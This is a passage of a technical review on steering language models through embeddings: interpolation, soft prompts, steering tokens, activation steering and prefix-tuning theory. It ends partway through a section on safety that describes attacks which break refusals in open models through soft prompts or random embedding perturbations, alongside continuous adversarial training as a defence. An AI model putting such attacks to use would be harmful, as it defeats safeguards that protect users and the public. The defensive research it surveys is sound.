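Marro and colleagues also built a larger test from 50 pairs of objects. For each pair they wrote four yes-or-no questions, about a property of both objects, of neither, of only the first, and of only the second. They took 40 steps between the two objects and measured the steepest change in probability, relative to its total range. An even change would score 1, and a complete jump in one step would score about 40. They also counted the questions for which the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 5 percentage points outside the range between its values at the two endpoints.

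| Model | Steepest change | Questions outside the endpoints' range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.0 | 24% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.1 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 10% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 9.3 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 | 23% |

The average steepness was 6.2, so the change is far from even but isn't a single jump. Some steepness is expected, because the softmax turns a steady change in logits into an S-shaped change in probability. If the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits moved steadily from +4 to −4, the score would be about 2. The higher scores suggest that the logits also change unevenly. However, half of the questions should have the same answer at both ends, and for those, small fluctuations can produce high scores. The results for Llama 2 and Phi-3 are less certain, since only about a third of the questions could be used with their tokenizers.

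About a fifth of the questions produced answers outside the endpoints' range. The best-known example comes from the prompt "The most common colour for ★ is". Llama 3, the first Gemma and Mistral answered "red" for apples and "yellow" for bananas, but "green" in between. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that apples and bananas can both be green, so "green" becomes the top answer once the evidence for the other two colours weakens. Either way, the endpoint answers alone would not have predicted "green".

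The researchers did the same with logical operators, moving from AND to OR, XOR or NAND, and from OR to NOR. The results looked like "fuzzy" operators, with truth values between true and false. But the models often gave wrong answers even for the ordinary operators, so a gradual change in their answers is weak evidence of how they handle logic.

Interpolation gives limited control. A user who knows how a model treats two words can usually get behavior in between and choose which word to move it toward. But the evidence covers only next-token predictions, and a long answer gives the model many more chances to switch abruptly.

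### Searching among random changes

*Soft Reasoning* makes use of the fact that changing one early token can change a whole answer. The method was developed by researchers at King's College London, the University of Warwick and the Alan Turing Institute to improve answers to reasoning problems, and it works as follows:

1. The model picks its most likely first token for the answer.
2. The method makes five copies of that token's embedding and adds different random noise to each.
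3. The model writes an answer from each copy, always choosing the most likely next token, so each noisy vector leads to one fixed answer.
4. The same model reads the five answers and writes a new one. Each candidate that agrees with it gets a point, and the probability the model gave to a candidate's text breaks ties.
5. A search procedure called Bayesian optimization uses these scores to choose another vector to try. It stops when the score settles, or after four rounds.

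The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks contain math problems, and the fourth, StrategyQA, contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps of common-sense reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3-8B answered correctly without worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
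|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 53.0 | 14.0 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Majority vote over five samples, best setting | 73.6 | 25.7 | 79.1 | 64.7 |
| Five different first tokens | 73.9 | 24.8 | 83.2 | 64.6 |
| *Soft Reasoning* without step 4's new answer | 76.8 | 26.3 | 86.7 | 66.2 |
| *Soft Reasoning* | 79.4 | 28.2 | 88.2 | 67.2 |

Most of *Soft Reasoning*'s improvement over a single answer comes from trying several times, since an ordinary majority vote achieves between two-thirds and four-fifths of it. The margins on GSM8K were smaller when the prompt included eight worked examples. One answer scored 77.4%, the best vote 81.1% and *Soft Reasoning* 84.3%.

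The remaining advantage could come from finding a good direction in the embedding space, or from producing more varied candidates and choosing well among them. Several results support the second explanation. On GSM8K, at least one candidate was correct for 92% of questions, compared with 85% when the method varied the first token instead. The search also stopped after the first round for 65% of the questions, before it had produced much evidence about which directions worked.

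The search also takes place in a random 50-dimensional slice of the 4,096-dimensional embedding space. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed stable across 50 different slices, which suggests that many directions work about equally well. If success depended on one particular direction, the choice of slice should matter a lot, because a slice typically captures only about 11% of the length of any given direction.

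The search rule made some difference on GSM8K, where replacing it with other standard rules lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. On GSM-Hard and StrategyQA, the difference was at most half a point, or one question in 200. The published ablations don't include a more direct test, which would draw every candidate at random while keeping the number of candidates and the method of choosing among them the same.

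It's also doubtful that the changes are small. The first candidates are centred on the original embedding, but the paper's appendix describes drawing later ones from a standard normal distribution, with no reference to the original. A vector drawn that way in 4,096 dimensions has a length of about 64, whereas word embeddings in some models have a length of about 1. Unless the code rescales these vectors, the later rounds discard the original word almost completely. Changing more tokens also lowered accuracy, which fell to 52% on GSM8K with noise on the first 20 tokens, about the same as for a single ordinary answer.

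da Luz, Brandão and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Reasoning in Language Models*, applied the method later in the answer, at the first point where the model was very unsure of the next token. These points often came at words such as "For" and "Since", which start a new step of reasoning. With Llama, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.6% on GSM8K and from 28.2% to 35.2% on GSM-Hard, but fell slightly on SVAMP. Their figures for the original method match the published ones, so this is not an independent replication. They also ran the search from five partial answers instead of one, so some of the gain may again come from having more candidates.

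*Soft Reasoning* is useful, but it mainly shows that a model's output is sensitive to noise in its input embeddings. Nobody chooses beforehand what a noisy vector should do, and when a vector leads to the right answer on one problem, its effect on another is unknown.

### What untrained vectors can do

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tested whether untrained vectors added to a prompt can improve reasoning. The researchers placed 10 to 20 random vectors before or after the prompt, with entries that matched the average and spread of those in the embedding table. They compared these with three methods that train such vectors for mathematics.

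In one experiment, they replaced all the trained vectors for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with random ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy changed from 72.3% to 75.1% for the first method, from 74.1% to 73.8% for the second and from 72.9% to 73.7% for the third. Scrambling the entries of each trained vector made little consistent difference either.

The vectors did affect the model's output. When the researchers deliberately overtrained the first method's vectors, accuracy fell to 4.2%. Random vectors could also have large effects. An untuned version of the model scored 34.4% on MATH-500 when prompted in a chat format it hadn't learned, and putting random vectors in front of the prompt raised this to 61.6%. But in Llama-3.1-8B, which has learned its chat format, they lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 85.8% to 76.3%.

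Random vectors act mostly at the start of an answer. If there are L of them and n ordinary tokens, the share of attention that goes to the random vectors is

w = L / (L + n eᵍ)

where the exponent g (not the gradient) measures how much better the ordinary tokens match what the model is looking for. If they match equally well, g is 0. Twenty random vectors then get 17% of the attention among 100 ordinary tokens, but only 2% among 1,000. In the experiments, g also tended to rise as the answer got longer, which reduced the share further. The random vectors can therefore push the model towards a different opening and then have little influence on the rest.

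This makes them a good source of variety. The model had 16 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest with only 30 problems. With new random vectors for each attempt, it solved 11 problems (37%) at least once. It solved 9 (30%) with the same random vectors for every attempt and 6 (20%) with ordinary sampling.

A larger test also found a gain but probably exaggerates it. On about 33,000 hard problems, the model solved 50% in at least one of eight attempts with random vectors, compared with 24% without them. The researchers had selected these problems because the model usually failed them without random vectors, so any method that fails on somewhat different problems would look better on this set.

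Given these results, higher accuracy on a reasoning test doesn't show that a trained vector contains useful content unless the vector also beats random vectors of similar length in the same position. Random vectors are much less likely to produce results such as single-sentence answers, because they would have to push nearly every answer in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Chosen and random changes of equal size

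*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) made the matched comparison more directly, using activation steering. It added a vector for writing analogies to the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. The overall score rose to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. Subtracting the vector lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that naturally call for analogies. This is good evidence of control, because the effect depends on the vector's direction and reverses when the direction is reversed.

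Random changes aren't always neutral, though. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used a direction in the hidden states to switch models between Chinese and English. This direction worked better than random vectors of equal length in every comparison, but the random vectors also shifted some larger Qwen models noticeably from Chinese to English. These models may default to English when their hidden states are disturbed. A vector that makes a model answer in English therefore needs a stricter test than one that makes it answer in Chinese.

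The difference between chosen and random edits is much smaller for changes to text. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens in Wikipedia passages and measured how much worse the models became at predicting the text. To choose replacements, they used an attack called HotFlip, in which they used gradients to list 50 promising replacements for a token, tried each one and kept the most damaging. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions.

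With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the prediction error of the smallest GPT-2 model rose from 3.92 to 5.38 under the attack and to 4.81 with random tokens. With up to 30% replaced, it rose to 11.03 and 8.52, respectively. The attack did more damage than random replacement in all six models tested, but in this model it raised the error only about 1.5 times as much, far below the 64 times in the linear example.

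One reason is that an attacker who edits text must replace whole tokens and can't move a vector a short way along the gradient. The linear approximation is inaccurate for changes that large. When HotFlip used the top-ranked replacement by gradient without testing alternatives, the error at the 30% setting reached only 8.91, not far above the result for random tokens. With 100 candidates to test, it reached 11.65. The single-candidate version probably also made fewer edits, because HotFlip skips any replacement that fails to raise the error. The attack also aims only to make predictions worse, so it shows that some edits do more damage than others, but not that an attacker can choose what the model writes.

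The results of the two studies of hidden states and the study of random vectors in the input seem to conflict over whether direction matters because the studies measured different things. Analogies and Chinese text are specific traits that a random vector is unlikely to produce reliably. A mathematics problem can have many routes to the right answer, so almost any disturbance may lead the model to a better one, especially if it gets several attempts. It is therefore more plausible that embedding methods control the output when they aim for a specific trait. A simple test would be to substitute a random vector of the same length in the same position.

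## How embedding control compares with instructions and activation steering

A user can ask for a short answer in Spanish in the prompt, so a trained vector is worth the effort only if it controls the model better than the written request or combines more reliably with other requests. Radevski and colleagues tested steering tokens against written instructions on both criteria, and also compared them with activation steering, LM-Steer and LoRA.

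### Turning an instruction into a vector

The method runs the same frozen model twice on each question. In the "teacher" run, the model reads the question followed by a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish". In the "student" run, it reads the question followed by a single vector in place of the instruction. Gradient descent changes only that vector, to bring the student's next-token probabilities close to the teacher's throughout a given answer. At each position of the answer, the loss is

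loss = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / S(v)), summed over every token v

where P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and S(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to "Los" and 10% to "The", while the student gives 50% to each. The loss is then about 0.37. It falls to 0.04 if the student moves to 80% and 20%, and to zero if the two match.

Before comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities, Radevski and colleagues divide the logits by 10. A token that leads another by 5 logits is normally about 148 times as probable, but only 1.6 times as probable after the division. The student therefore has to match the teacher on unlikely tokens as well as the top choice. They train each steering token on 50,000 prompts, with answers from a larger Qwen3 model, and vary the teacher's instruction among ten wordings so that the vector doesn't depend on any one of them.

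To request two behaviours at once, the method trains another vector to mean "and" and places it between two steering tokens, rather than just putting the tokens side by side. During this training, the teacher receives two written instructions, and the student receives the two steering tokens with the "and" vector between them. The steering tokens stay frozen. Training the same "and" vector on many different pairs should make it work for combining behaviours in general.

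An extra term in the loss discourages the "and" vector from turning into a copy of some steering token:

penalty = 0.5 × Σ cos²(a, b), summed over the steering tokens b used in this stage

Here a is the "and" vector, and the penalty is zero when a is at right angles to every steering token. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty raised accuracy on new pairs from 55% to 71% when training started from the embedding of the ordinary word "and". The evidence for the penalty is weaker in the main tests, which start from a vector of zeros. Accuracy there was 67% to 68% without the penalty and 69% with the chosen weight of 0.5, but only 65% with a weight of 0.25 and 64% with a weight of 1.

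### Fifteen behaviours that a program can check

The test covers 15 behaviours: answering in a given language, within a range of word counts, in a given letter case or in a set number of sentences. A program can check each of them, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. The researchers trained the "and" vector without four of these behaviours: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. An "unseen" combination includes at least one of these four. Each of the four still had its own fully trained steering token, so only the combination was new.

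Each combination was tried on 1,000 new questions, and an answer counted as successful only if it met every requirement. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that succeeded, averaged over the possible orders of the requests. The last column shows the quality of the successful answers to pairs of requests, which a larger Qwen3 model graded from 1 to 5.

| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Three seen behaviours | Three, some unseen | Quality |
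|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tokens plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 | 4.9 |
| Steering tokens with trained "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 4.9 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 4.9 |
| Steering tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 | 4.8 |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 4.8 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 | 4.7 |
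| LM-Steer | 18.1 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Activation steering | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Steering tokens beat written instructions by about five percentage points on unseen combinations of behaviours and roughly tied with them on seen ones. With a single behaviour, tokens scored 92.0% and instructions 91.7%. The gain therefore comes from combining behaviours, and the trained "and" vector accounts for it, since tokens without that vector did worse than instructions.

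The student can outperform its own teacher, possibly because training averages over ten wordings and many thousands of answers from a larger model, while each prompt in the instruction baseline used one wording picked at random. Nobody tuned that wording, so the comparison is between a heavily trained method and an untrained one. The largest gains also came from combinations that included title case, which suggests that part of the advantage is specific to that format.

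### Results in other models

Of the eight models, Qwen3-8B gives the most favourable results for steering tokens on unseen pairs. The next table shows accuracy on unseen combinations, with pairs before the slash and triples after it.

| Model | Instructions | Steering tokens | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 / 55.6 | 69.1 / 60.7 | 69.2 / 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.8 / 54.0 | 76.9 / 59.5 | 76.3 / 62.9 |
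| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 / 61.4 | 75.2 / 68.0 | 78.3 / 69.2 |
| Llama3-3B | 66.7 / 33.8 | 69.3 / 33.9 | 74.9 / 43.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 67.8 / 40.2 | 67.0 / 39.5 | 76.3 / 52.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.2 / 32.5 | 53.2 / 35.5 | 53.5 / 37.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 56.8 / 30.9 | 56.9 / 28.4 | 60.9 / 37.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 39.9 / 21.1 | 37.4 / 18.8 | 49.5 / 26.7 |

On pairs, tokens did no better than instructions in Llama3-8B and Gemma3-4B, and led by 0.2 points or less in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo-7B. On triples, tokens had a clear lead only in the Qwen models, with a smaller lead in SmolLM3-3B.

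Combining embedding control with written instructions gave the more dependable result, beating instructions alone in all eight models, by as much as 12.7 points for threes in Llama3-8B. Part of this gain may come from making each request twice. The baselines don't include a prompt that repeats the written instructions, which would have been a useful comparison.

The order of the requests also matters. Radevski and colleagues measured the gap between the best and worst orders of the same requests. For pairs of requests in Qwen3-8B, the average gap was 4 to 5 points with tokens and 5 to 8 with instructions, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. For sets of three, it was 21 to 26 points with tokens and 15 to 18 with instructions. Having more possible orders widens the gap by itself, and three requests have six orders while a pair has two, but the gap widened more with tokens than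 with instructions.

Steering tokens did worse than instructions when four requests were combined. The researchers added a steering token for answers in JSON, a structured data format, to Qwen3-14B. Tokens alone met all four requirements 53.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for instructions and 67.5% for both together. With tokens alone, the success rate varied by as much as 60 percentage points depending on their order. The "and" vector, which was trained only on pairs of requests, therefore worked fairly well for three requests but badly for four.

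### Why strict requirements hurt two of the baselines

LM-Steer reweights the words a model is about to write, which suits preferences such as a warmer tone, because a review can sound positive even if a few of its words don't. A requirement such as "uppercase only" allows no exceptions, so a method that gets each word right 95% of the time, independently, gets a whole 30-word answer right only 21% of the time. A word count is even harder to meet, because the right next token depends on how many words the model has already written. LM-Steer acts only on the final hidden state, which may carry little information about that count.

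The way the researchers combined behaviours probably made LM-Steer's results worse. They store each steering matrix as a product of two smaller ones, AB. Adding the matrices for two behaviours, as Han and colleagues do, gives

A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

The formula in the appendix of Radevski and colleagues adds the smaller matrices first and then multiplies:

(A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂) = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁

The last two terms mix the behaviours in a way that neither matrix learned in training. If the code follows this formula, 13.4% understates what LM-Steer can do with pairs, though LM-Steer would still be a poor fit for strict requirements.

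The activation-steering baseline is also weak evidence against the method in general. It adds vectors only at the tenth layer, and it adds two or three at once, each at a strength chosen on single behaviours. A quality grade of 1.1 out of 5 suggests that the combined vectors broke the model's output. Radevski and colleagues cite earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues, in which activation steering alone did much worse than instructions, but using both worked better than instructions alone. Radevski and colleagues didn't test that combination.

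### Activation steering in free text

Activation steering does much better on softer properties. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used it to change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries. They tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

To make each steering vector, they wrote 100 pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property, such as a cheerful and a gloomy version of the same statement. They ran both texts in each pair through the model, subtracted one hidden state from the other at a chosen layer, and averaged the differences. While the model wrote a summary, they added λ times this vector to the hidden state at that layer. A negative λ reverses the direction.

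All the properties except toxicity responded well. In the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08, close to neutral. A prompt asking for an optimistic view raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 with λ = 1 and to 0.79 with λ = 2. Prompting improved more than steering as model size increased, and matched it in larger models.

The stronger control lowered the quality of the summaries, while prompts had almost no effect on it. When λ was above 2 or below −2, the models began to invent facts that suited the target property, and at higher strengths they repeated the same few words. Steering for sentiment produced more invented facts than steering for readability, probably because changing the sentiment affects what a summary reports as well as how it reads. Larger models could be steered more strongly before quality fell.

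As with steering tokens, adding a written instruction gave the best results. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction with λ at 0.5, while steering alone needed about 1.5, and the lower strength avoids most of the damage.

Side effects on other properties were mostly small but not symmetrical. Steering a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment didn't make them noticeably more toxic. The published quality grades for steering tokens cover only answers that met all the requirements, and they don't measure whether a token for length also changes something else, such as tone.

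An average can also hide cases where steering fails or backfires. Braun's 2025 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tests the same kind of vector in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and also when the steering direction clearly separated examples of the behaviour from their opposites.

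Suppose three pairs give the differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.4, −0.4). Their average, (0.2, 0.2), points the opposite way from the third difference, so adding it pushes cases like the third away from the behaviour. If the differences were (1, 0.2), (1, 0) and (1, −0.2), adding their average, (1, 0), would help in all three cases. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to describe a behaviour. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so better prompts don't seem to solve the problem. The results may not carry over to free text from newer models, because the questions had only two possible answers and the model dates from 2023.

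A vector's length is a poor measure of how much it disturbs the output, so limiting its strength is only a rough way to protect quality. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a vector to the final hidden state and penalize half the variance of the resulting logit changes, weighted by the model's own token probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 gives a penalty of 0.125 if the token has a probability of 50%, but only about 0.0005 if it has a probability of 0.1%. Raising every logit by the same amount gives no penalty. For small changes, the penalty closely matches the shift in the next-token probabilities.

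Their method tunes the vectors separately for each prompt, using scores from a reward function. It found higher-scoring answers than the alternatives in six of seven combinations of model and task, and its answers were about as coherent and diverse as those from generating many answers and keeping the best. But it has to generate many answers too, so it's better suited to improving one important answer than to setting a standing preference.

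### Data and access

The methods differ in both their requirements and their results. The table shows how many examples researchers used per behaviour in these studies. This may be far more than necessary, since about 2,000 examples were enough for a neologism.

| Method | Examples per behaviour | Access needed to create it | Access needed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | None | None | Text prompt |
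| Activation steering | 100 pairs | Hidden states | Hidden states at the chosen layer |
| LM-Steer | 50,000 | Final hidden states and output table | Final hidden states |
| Steering token | 50,000 | Gradients through the whole model | Input embeddings |
| LoRA | 50,000 | Gradients through the model | The model's layers |

A customer who can only send text to a company's model can steer it only with instructions. For someone who runs an open model, activation steering takes by far the least work to set up, and its strength is easy to adjust with λ. Steering tokens take much more training. In the published tests they are either present or absent, so we don't know whether scaling one up or down would adjust its strength. Once trained, however, a steering token is just another input vector, so the software that runs the model doesn't need to change anything inside the layers.

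### What a prefix can change in a frozen layer

Steering tokens usually did about as well as instructions, and never dramatically better. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi give a theoretical reason to expect such limits. They study prefixes, which are vectors placed in front of the text. A soft prompt adds them only at the input, while prefix tuning adds trained vectors at every layer.

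Prefix tuning can do anything a soft prompt can, because its deeper vectors can be set to whatever the model would have computed from the soft prompt. Any limit on prefix tuning therefore applies to soft prompts and written prompts too. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reported a large drop in performance when only the input vectors were trained. Lester and colleagues later found that training the input vectors alone was enough in very large models.

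The limit concerns a single attention layer. Take the last "the" in "Alice bought some apples at the", and suppose that one attention head gives 60% of its attention to "apples", 30% to "bought" and 10% to "Alice". A prefix vector takes some share a of the attention, and the softmax shrinks everything else in proportion:

new weight = (1 − a) × old weight

If a is 0.5, the three words get 30%, 15% and 5%. "Apples" still gets twice as much as "bought", and no prefix can change that ratio. The output of the head becomes

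y′ = a v + (1 − a) y

where y is the old output and v is the prefix's value vector, which is the same for every text. If y is (2, 0), v is (0, 4) and a is 0.5, the new output is (1, 2). The text affects how far the output moves towards v, but not where v is. Retraining the layer's weights, by contrast, could make the head look for different words altogether.

This result doesn't cover every form of embedding control. TinyTE adds one vector to the embedding of every word in the text, so even in the first layer it can change how a head divides its attention among those words, which no number of vectors placed in front of the text can do.

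Steering tokens are another partial exception, because they come after the question. A prefix at the start of the text can't attend to the question, so its keys and values at every layer are the same whatever the question is. A steering token can attend to the question in the first layer, so its keys and values in later layers can depend on it. Petrov and colleagues note that their results may not hold for soft prompts placed after the input, and leave open whether such prompts are more powerful.

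### Bringing out skills and teaching new ones

Petrov and colleagues used very small models to test whether the limit matters in practice. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After they retrained all the weights, it sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a one-vector prefix instead, accuracy was 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't make it attend to the largest first.

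A prefix worked well when the model already had the skill. Another model, trained on four tasks with no indication of which one to do, guessed and got each right about a quarter of the time. With a separate prefix for each task, accuracy rose to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model, a prefix could also combine two known skills, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it appears. In a four-layer model, LoRA learned that counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained values scored 0%.

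This fits the results for steering tokens. The models in that study can already write in Spanish, use capital letters and keep an answer short. The vector selects and combines those skills, something the small prefixes also did well. It is less clear how far the failures carry over to large models, because a large model has many more skills to combine and few tasks are entirely new to it.

The one-layer limit also doesn't carry over to deeper models, because a prefix changes the first layer's outputs, which are the second layer's inputs, and so can change attention there. For a simplified pair of layers, Petrov and colleagues show that the prefix adds terms to the attention score between two positions, each depending on only one of the positions. Retraining the weights can also change how the score depends on the two together. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026)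 restates the limit with the same qualification, that adding a prefix to a layer leaves the ratios unchanged only within that layer.

Measurements in larger models suggest that fixed attention ratios aren't the main obstacle in practice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed attention patterns substantially but still performed badly. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows a prefix to draw attention to itself and to alter later layers. The paper points instead to the balance between prefix and text. A short prefix gets little attention in a long text, while a long prefix takes attention away from what the user wrote. Each prefix vector also needs both a key that attracts attention and a value that pushes the output in a useful direction.

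### What the universality theorems assume

A second line of theory seems to contradict the first. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a single frozen attention head can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, given the right prefix. The same team proved the limit. Petrov (2025) writes in his thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, that he had set out to find functions no prompt could produce, failed, and proved himself wrong.

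The proof turns the prefix into a table of examples. Each prefix vector stores one possible input and its desired output. When a real input arrives, the head attends most to the stored inputs closest to it and returns a weighted average of their outputs. If the table contains the input 1 with output 10 and the input 2 with output 20, an input halfway between them gives about 15. More entries and sharper attention improve the approximation. The prefix can't change how the words of the text attend to each other, but the proof only needs the input to attend to the prefix, so both theorems can be true.

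The proof relies on demanding assumptions. "Pretrained" in the title means that the weights are fixed, but they are chosen by hand to make the lookup work. The proof ignores rounding errors and some standard parts of a language model, such as the step that rescales vectors, and it lets the prefix vectors be as long as necessary. The basic theorem covers a single input vector of length 1. For whole sequences, the main construction needs two more layers than the sequence has tokens, although another version uses three layers.

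The prefix can also be absurdly long. For an allowed error ε and inputs on a sphere of dimension m, the proof's bound on its length grows roughly as

1 / ε^(10 + 14m + 4m²)

The smallest m the theorem covers is 8, where the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, more than 10¹¹³. A better proof might give a much lower bound, but this one is too large to be informative about prefixes of practical length, let alone a single steering token.

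*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that the weights need not be hand-picked. Even a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any sufficiently smooth function if given the right soft prompt. The prompt again makes the network average the outputs of nearby examples, and there is a trade-off between the number of vectors, their length and their dimension. Because the network is untrained, everything specific to the function must come from the prompt, whereas steering relies on what the model has learned.

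Written prompts have a limit that soft prompts, at least in theory, do not. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that no fixed model can solve every task with a text prompt if the prompt's length grows no faster than a power of the answers' length. Counting gives a sense of why. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, but a set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has about 10³⁰¹ possible answer keys, so most of the keys can't have a prompt of their own. A soft prompt made of one vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings.

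A real model can use at least some of this extra room. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations in a search that wasn't exhaustive. But a steering token has to produce a chosen behaviour on every question, and these counts don't measure that.

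*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic account of the limit for a model that has learned from data. It treats the model as a predictor that learns a range of possible tasks in training and uses the prompt to infer which one applies. Suppose a model has learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. After a prompt with 90 heads in 100 flips, it gives heads a probability of about 90%. No sequence of flips can make it predict as if the coin were either 10% or 90% heads but nothing in between. The evidence always narrows its prediction to one range of biases, so reaching that target requires changing the weights.

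## What embedding control means for alignment

A vector that makes a model's answers shorter or warmer could also change whether the model refuses a harmful request. How much this matters for safety depends mostly on who can change the vector and whether anyone else would notice.

### Who can change an embedding

Someone who can only type text into a chatbot chooses among its existing embeddings and can't change them or send new ones. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that planting hidden behaviour in the embedding layer requires direct access to the model, which makes it hard to do through a company's interface.

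Anyone who downloads an open model can change its embeddings, but only in their own copy. A distributor who uploads a modified copy affects everyone who downloads it. A host, which runs the model on its own computers for other people, can change the embeddings for all of its users or just one.

Users who can send images or sound can give a model some input vectors that no text produces, because an encoder turns the images or sound into vectors that need not match any token. However, they can't choose these vectors freely, as someone who can set the input vectors directly can.

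### Refusals on inputs that no text produces

Developers mostly teach models to refuse harmful requests by training them on text, which the model receives only as vectors from its embedding table, perhaps 100,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. This training doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse when given other vectors. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) found that refusals in several open models fail for some vectors outside the table. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis et al., 2026) found that refusals in six open models fail under small random changes to the embeddings, although two of the six rarely refused even without these changes.

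One reply is to include such inputs in the safety training. Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and teaching it to handle them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied this to the embeddings of chat models. For each harmful request, the training program alternates between two steps:

1. With the model frozen, it looks for a small change δ to the request's embeddings that makes a harmful answer more likely.
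2. With δ fixed, it adjusts the model's weights so that the model refuses anyway.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the loss for the second step as

loss = −α log( p(refusal | e + δ) / p(harmful answer | e + δ) ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

Here e stands for the request's embeddings, and α sets the weight of refusing relative to being useful. With α = 0.5, the first term is about 1.15 if the harmful answer is ten times as probable as the refusal, and −1.15 if the refusal is ten times as probable. Without the second term, the model could lower the loss by refusing everything. After training, the developer releases a model that has new weights and reads ordinary embeddings.

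This takes much less computation than adversarial training on text, because gradient descent can search among vectors directly, whereas a search for harmful prompts has to try many combinations of tokens. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for the leading text-based method of the time. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that the text-based method needed 299 times as much computation over the whole training run.

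Surprisingly, text attacks succeeded less often against all five models trained with this method. The training changed each embedding by only 5% to 10% of the length of an average token's vector, far too little to turn one word into another. Training a Gemma model the same way but without changing the embeddings gave no protection.

Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation. They study a far simpler system, a small attention network without a softmax that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper limit on its error under attack, and this limit falls as the radius ε of the embedding changes grows. The main term contains the fraction

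1 / (s⁴ + ε⁴)

where s is the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix, a measure of how much the matrix shrinks some directions. If s is 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the fraction, but raising it to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01%. Unless s is also very small, then, the theory says little about changes as small as those used in practice. A lower limit on the error also doesn't guarantee that the error itself is lower.

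### The cost in usefulness

Fu and Wang tested the standard method on six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, attack success is averaged over six kinds of text attack. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, is how often a judge model chose the tested model's answers over those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
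| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
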